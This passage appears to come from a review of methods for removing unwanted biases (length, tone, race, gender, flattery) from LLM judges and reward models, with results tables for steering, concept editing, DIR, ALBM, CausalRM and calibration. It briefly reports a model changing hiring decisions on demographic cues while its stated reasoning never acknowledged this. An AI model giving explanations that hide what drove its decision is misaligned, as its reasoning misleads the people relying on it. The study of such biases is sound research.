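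To find the direction for each influence, they kept only the pairs in which the change had lowered the score by at least two points. They subtracted the original answer's last-token activation from the altered answer's. They summarised these differences in several ways, including the geometric median, which is an average less affected by outliers, and the line along which the differences varied most. They also trained a linear classifier to separate original from altered answers and used the direction it relied on.

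To correct a score, they subtracted a multiple of the direction from the altered answer's activation at one layer. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of added notes. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the altered and original score distributions that each correction closed. The gap is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last column gives the results when a language model rewrote the answer to neutralise the note.

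| Note added to the answer | Steering, answers used for fitting | Steering, held-out answers | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims lack cited sources | 62 | 54 | 11 |
| Most reviewers disliked it | 61 | 51 | 9 |
| AI output that nobody has reviewed | 52 | 45 | 15 |

Steering restored about half of the lost score on new answers, far more than rewriting did. Xu and colleagues present steering as a test of whether the directions affect scores, not as a way to correct judges.

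The design isolates bias well. The added notes leave the answer's content intact, so a direction based on the differences between the two versions shouldn't contain information about completeness or correctness. Human raters who compared the versions scored their quality as nearly equal, with averages between 2.96 and 3.04 on a scale where 3 meant no difference.

For the same reason, the experiment reveals little about lost signal. Every answer that received the correction had lost at least two points because of an irrelevant note, so raising its score was always appropriate. The results don't show how the same steering would affect an answer that reviewers disliked because it was wrong, or a medical claim that really needed a source. In ordinary use, a poor rating from earlier reviewers is often evidence of poor quality, particularly for a judge that can't check the facts. The researchers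 removed that connection by assigning the notes without regard to quality.

The direction may also partly encode low scores in general, since Xu and colleagues selected pairs by how far the score fell. Subtracting it would then raise the scores of bad answers too. To limit how strongly they steered, they checked that the judge still ranked answers in roughly the same order as it had before the notes. Steering closed 38% to 45% of the gap while keeping the rank correlation at 0.85 or higher. This check keeps the judge consistent with its original scores, even if those scores were inaccurate.

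Length was among the seven influences, but the corrective tests didn't cover it. Shortening an answer lowered its score by 0.60 points on average, even though raters found the rewritten versions about as good. Xu and colleagues kept the content the same in these rewrites, so steering along the resulting direction would still need testing on answers where extra length adds something useful.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

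People widely agree that race and gender should not affect a model's decision when it screens job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed both from the activations of four open models. They tested the models on real résumés from information technology, changing only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Each model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get an interview.

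In a simple version of the task, instructions to avoid discrimination kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The gaps returned when the prompt described a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants. The written explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged this.

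Karvonen and Marks estimated the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. They first tried plain projection, which worked for two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They then used *affine concept editing*, which replaces the component along a direction with a neutral value instead of zero:

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u.

Here u is the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If the averages were, say, 9 and 11, projection would move every applicant to 0, far from the values later layers normally receive, while the affine edit would move everyone to 10. In a reward model edited just before the final score, the difference between the two edits would be a constant that cancels when comparing answers. Inside a judge, the difference can matter a great deal because the later layers are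 nonlinear. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit at every token and every layer.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the researchers removed the names and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni group, even though they had estimated the directions from explicit signals of race. Hiding information is a harder way to remove this kind of bias, because a college can be both a proxy for race and a real qualification. *PopResume* showed that the same can be true of résumé details more generally.

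Removing an irrelevant attribute still had side effects. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The models had no legitimate use for an applicant's race on MMLU, so the edit must have disturbed something else. In hiring tests where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

That stability is reassuring, but a model could accept the same number of applicants and choose worse ones. Karvonen and Marks couldn't test for this directly because they had no measure of how well the applicants would do the job. Their case that little is lost rests mainly on the design, in which the same résumé appears under different names, and a name isn't evidence of whether an applicant is qualified. That reasoning doesn't extend to length and confidence, which may be related to quality.

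No later study appears to have repeated the removal, but several have examined the bias it targeted. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models with 24,024 paired applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. Newer models showed either no racial gap or one in favour of Black applicants, which fits the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks observed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) also reports an advantage for female and Black candidates. It found a penalty for disabled candidates as well, which an edit to race and gender directions would not be designed to remove.

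A model may select demographic groups for interview at equal rates and still treat them differently internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies directions for perceived expertise and shows that steering along them changes hiring rates. Activations along these directions differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions did not directly show a difference. Editing the race direction could therefore equalise decisions in one test but leave a difference in perceived expertise that affects decisions elsewhere.

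## Experiments that retrain or recalibrate evaluators to keep the useful part

Projection and steering edit an evaluator after training. A developer who can retrain the evaluator, or adjust its scores against human labels, has other ways to reduce unwarranted reliance on a feature while keeping the evidence it provides. These methods all need information about which part of the feature's influence is unwarranted, which they get from rewritten answers, a measurement such as word count, differences between raters, or the human labels themselves.

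### Training on rewritten pairs

Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewritten pairs from them. Half of the rewrites change an answer's length and are meant to keep its content, for example by adding or cutting filler and repetition. The others keep the length and change the content, for example by replacing essential details with uninformative sentences.

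They then looked for verdicts that depended on length. Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length to produce A′, and the reference model compares A′ with B. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of such rewrites reverse the verdict, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion. For each reversal, the new reward model learns to prefer B to A′. It also learns to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content.

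This works only if A′ is as good as A apart from its length. Kim and colleagues sort lengths into five bands and allow rewrites that cross up to three of them, so a rewrite may have to cut an answer from more than 377 tokens to fewer than 98. Few answers could be cut that much without losing content. Cutting the ibuprofen answer with the warning to the length of the short one would remove most of the warning, and a change in the reward model's verdict would then be correct. Lengthening an answer with filler can also make it worse.

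The new label also contradicts the recorded preference for A, and it corrects a bias only if people chose A because it was long. If they chose A for its content and A′ keeps that content, the new label is wrong. If A′ has lost the content, the label may be right, but the reward model learns nothing about length bias from it.

Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the rewrites had kept the content. But they trained it on the same rewrites, labelling every length rewrite "same content" and every content rewrite "different content", so it may have learned only to tell the two styles of rewriting apart. It rejected only about 1% of the pairs. Human raters would have been a better check.

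The table shows how retraining changed the accuracy of an existing reward model, in percent.

| Test | Guessing | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 50 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 50 | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| RewardBench 2, average of five categories | 25 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, much shorter answer preferred | 50 | 24.9 | 49.3 |

The original model chose the longer answer in three quarters of the Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter one. The retrained model did so about half the time, which is less biased but no better than chance. Both models are close to guessing on the general benchmarks, so the results can't show that the retrained one still judges content. Its lower chat accuracy suggests that it lost a cue that had worked there.

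Reinforcement learning gave better results. A language model trained against the original reward model won 28% of comparisons with Llama 2 7B Chat. Training against either of two reward models built with these pairs raised that to between 31% and 33%, with answers little more than half as long. Shorter answers alone don't explain the higher win rate. Kim and colleagues also tested ODIN, an older method that learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. Its answers were equally short but won only 11% of comparisons, though the training settings were different.

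### Penalising information about length

Word counts are much cheaper than rewrites. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use them in a method called DIR, which adds a penalty to ordinary preference training:

loss = preference loss + λ × (estimated information about which answer is longer).

A small neural network estimates the information by predicting, from the difference between the two answers' hidden states, whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The penalty measures how much more probability the network gives to the correct label than to labels from other pairs. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions and changing the reward model to make prediction harder. Unlike linear erasure, this can also reduce nonlinear traces of length.

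With zero information about length, the reward model's verdicts would be unrelated to which answer is longer, even when the longer answer is better because it is more thorough. DIR has no separate way to distinguish legitimate signal from bias. It keeps some legitimate signal only because the preference loss counteracts the penalty on information about length, and λ controls the balance between the two.

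Li and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1, the reward model was about as biased as one trained without the penalty. As λ increased to 1, bias fell and accuracy on RewardBench peaked. At 10, bias was lowest, but accuracy had dropped significantly, which they call over-correction. At λ = 1, the most accurate setting, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench was still 0.468, compared with 0.533 without the penalty. Much of that remaining correlation is probably unwarranted, because the better and worse answers in RM-Bench span the same range of styles.

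Results on RM-Bench at the two higher strengths, in percent, show what the stronger penalty changed.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 70.1 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty reduced the gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 41 points to 10, with almost no change in the mean. It also lowered the score on Normal pairs, where the two answers have the same style, by 2.3 points, so it probably removed some information about content. A developer who tested only on Hard pairs would choose λ = 10, and one who tested on RewardBench would choose λ = 1. The best strength depends on the comparisons used to set it, which is also a problem for BIASREDUCER's accuracy budget.

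At λ = 1, reinforcement learning produced a model that averaged 66.2% on nine tasks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark. The model's answers to difficult chat prompts were also shorter, at 679 tokens instead of 754. A cruder correction, which subtracted one point of reward per thousand tokens, lowered the nine-task average to 61.4% and accuracy on school mathematics from 83.9% to 76.0%.

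Li and colleagues also penalised two features at once. They added "Yes, you are right." to some of the training answers, more often to the preferred ones, and then tested whether the reward model would favour a worse answer that began with the phrase. In one version of this test, accuracy was 82.6% with no penalty, 88.6% with a penalty on the phrase, and 84.4% with penalties on both the phrase and length. Adding the length penalty therefore removed about 70% of the protection against flattery. Both biases were still smaller than with no penalty.

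### Letting the question set the weight on length

A single λ applies to every question, although some questions call for longer answers than others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five" with a question about what gives garlic its spice. Their method, ALBM, splits the reward into two scores and recombines them:

reward = quality score + (weight for this question) × length score.

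Training pushes the quality score's correlation with word count towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. A third component takes only the question as input and sets the weight. This suits the "wanted length" diagram, in which readers want different lengths for different tasks.

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with training on data balanced for length. They used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and the correlation between score and length.

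| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | −0.02 |

The two uniform corrections made the reward model much more accurate on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, and less accurate by about as much where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell because people had preferred the longer answer in about 59% of the pairs. ALBM kept more of the ordinary model's accuracy on those pairs and was the only correction that improved overall accuracy.

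Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they didn't, regardless of what the question required. If raters chose a padded answer because it looked thorough, a reward model that did the same would count as correct. The test therefore can't distinguish a reward model that keeps a legitimate preference for detail from one that restores the raters' bias.

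The overall gain was also inconsistent. In four further tests with other datasets or base models, ALBM always beat the two uniform corrections but beat the uncorrected reward model only once. On technical questions, for example, its accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 60.7% without correction.

GPT-4o compared each model's answers after reinforcement learning with those of a model trained against the ordinary reward model. ALBM's answers won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. Training on balanced data clearly overcorrected. Average answer length fell from 198 before reinforcement learning to 125, and the answers won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

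The same design would help less with confidence. In the earlier example, the right weight on a plain tone was twice the probability that the answer is correct, minus one. A component that reads only the question could learn to reward a plain tone on easy questions and penalise it on hard ones, but it would give the tone the same weight in right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Learning which factors are legitimate

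Ng and colleagues study when a developer can recover the legitimate factors behind an answer. Their first result assumes that the developer has a marker for the suspect feature, such as a word count, and that the text preserves all the hidden factors, so that someone could in principle work them out from it. The marker needs only two values, but any event involving the suspect factors must be more likely at some value of the marker than at another. Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the data recovers everything independent of the marker, though possibly in a different coordinate system.

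The other result needs no marker but relies on differences between raters. It assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and that the weights vary enough between raters. It also assumes that every rater uses all the legitimate factors and that no spurious factor influences every rater. Length may well influence every rater, which would violate the last assumption.

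Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a marker. They trained a network to compress text into two groups of hidden variables and reconstruct it, penalizing any dependence between one group and the marker. The reward model then used only that group.

In one experiment, the reward model judged whether shoe reviews were positive or negative. In training, all the positive reviews mentioned colour and all the negative ones mentioned size, and the researchers varied this link in the test reviews. The method's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The method therefore relied much less on the shortcut, but 60% is poor for an easy task. The experiment is also of little use for understanding partly informative features, because mentioning colour is not a reason to call a review positive.

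*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that needs neither a marker nor several raters and splits the hidden state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part affects the score, and training limits how much information it can hold. Training also teaches a second network to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and changes that part so that the predictions fail. The two parts together must be able to reconstruct the original hidden state, which discourages the model from discarding information.

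In practice, the causal part contains whatever helps predict the recorded preferences. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, and the objective doesn't exclude it. The second network doesn't fix this, because it only removes predictive information from the part the score already ignores.

CausalRM still did well in mathematics. A language model trained against it answered 74.0% of problems correctly, compared with 67.8% after training against an ordinary reward model. On five other mathematics datasets, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. These gains can't come from an evaluator's bias toward a style, because the researchers checked the answers against known solutions. CausalRM's scores for preferred solutions also hardly varied with length, while the other reward models tended to give longer ones lower scores.

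Yang and colleagues then added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test answers where the phrase was uninformative, this lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. CausalRM's objective doesn't fully explain its smaller drop, because the phrase was a good predictor of the training labels. InfoRM, an older method that limits information without splitting the hidden state, lost 4.0 points, so the limit may provide much of the protection. But the limit alone was not enough in mathematics, where training against InfoRM led to an accuracy of only 48.0%.

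### Calibrating a judge's confidence

A developer can also leave the evaluator's activations alone and correct its output. A judge is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. *Multicalibration*, a standard from research on algorithmic fairness, requires this within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. For every group and every level of confidence v,

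share of correct answers in the group at confidence v ≈ v.

The groups might be long answers, hedged answers and answers to medical questions. To meet the standard, an algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level at which the judge's confidence differs from the rate observed in the human labels. It moves the judge's confidence towards that rate and repeats the search until no large differences remain. CaLLM (2026) uses corrections of this kind to fit judges' confidence to human labels within groups.

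The aim is to give a feature as much influence as the labels support. Suppose again that 80% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones are correct, and that the two kinds are equally common. A judge that can't check the facts gives every plain answer a 90% chance of being correct and every hedged answer a 30% chance. The table compares calibration with a correction that removes all influence of tone. The last column is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

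| Judge | Plain answers | Hedged answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Influence of tone removed | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Calibrated within groups | 80% | 40% | 0.20 |

The original judge relies too much on tone, but removing that influence makes its estimates worse. Calibration narrows the gap from 60 points to 40, the actual difference in accuracy. In causal fairness terms, this is close to predictive parity, the standard that results from allowing every route between the feature and the outcome.

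Calibration works on averages, so it can't separate answers that have the same confidence and belong to the same groups. If a judge gives the padded ibuprofen answer and the one with the warning the same score, and both count only as "long", calibration changes both scores by the same amount. Adding a group for answers that mention risks would help, but the developer would have to think of it and collect enough labels. The correction also fits only the kinds of answers in the labelled data.

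### Data, cost and biased labels

Projection needs only matched pairs and some labelled answers for choosing its strength, with no retraining. The table compares it with the other methods and shows what happens if every rater favours long answers.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | If every rater favours length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Matched pairs | Writing the pairs | Can reduce the bias if the pairs hold quality fixed |
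| Rewritten pairs | Rewrites that preserve quality | Many rewrites, then retraining | Can reduce the bias if the rewrites hold quality fixed |
| DIR | Preferences and word counts | About a third more training time | Reduces the bias along with some legitimate signal |
| ALBM | Preferences and word counts | Retraining | Can learn the bias as a wish for longer answers |
| Separation with a marker | Preferences and a marker | Training two models | Removes everything linked to length |
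| CausalRM | Preferences | Retraining with extra components | Can keep the bias as a "causal" factor |
| Calibration | Quality labels for every group | Human labelling | Keeps the bias if the labels contain it |

Methods that use labels to set how much length counts can keep legitimate signal but, like SPLINCE, they also keep any bias in those labels. Methods that use only word counts avoid this problem, but they don't distinguish longer answers that are more thorough from those that are just padded.

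To tell the two apart, the developer needs labels from a source that doesn't share the raters' bias, such as an answer key or experts with time to check each claim. Even a modest number of these labels could help the developer choose λ or the strength of a projection, and check whether ALBM's extra credit for length goes to better answers. Calibration needs more labels, because every group must contain enough labelled answers at each level of confidence.
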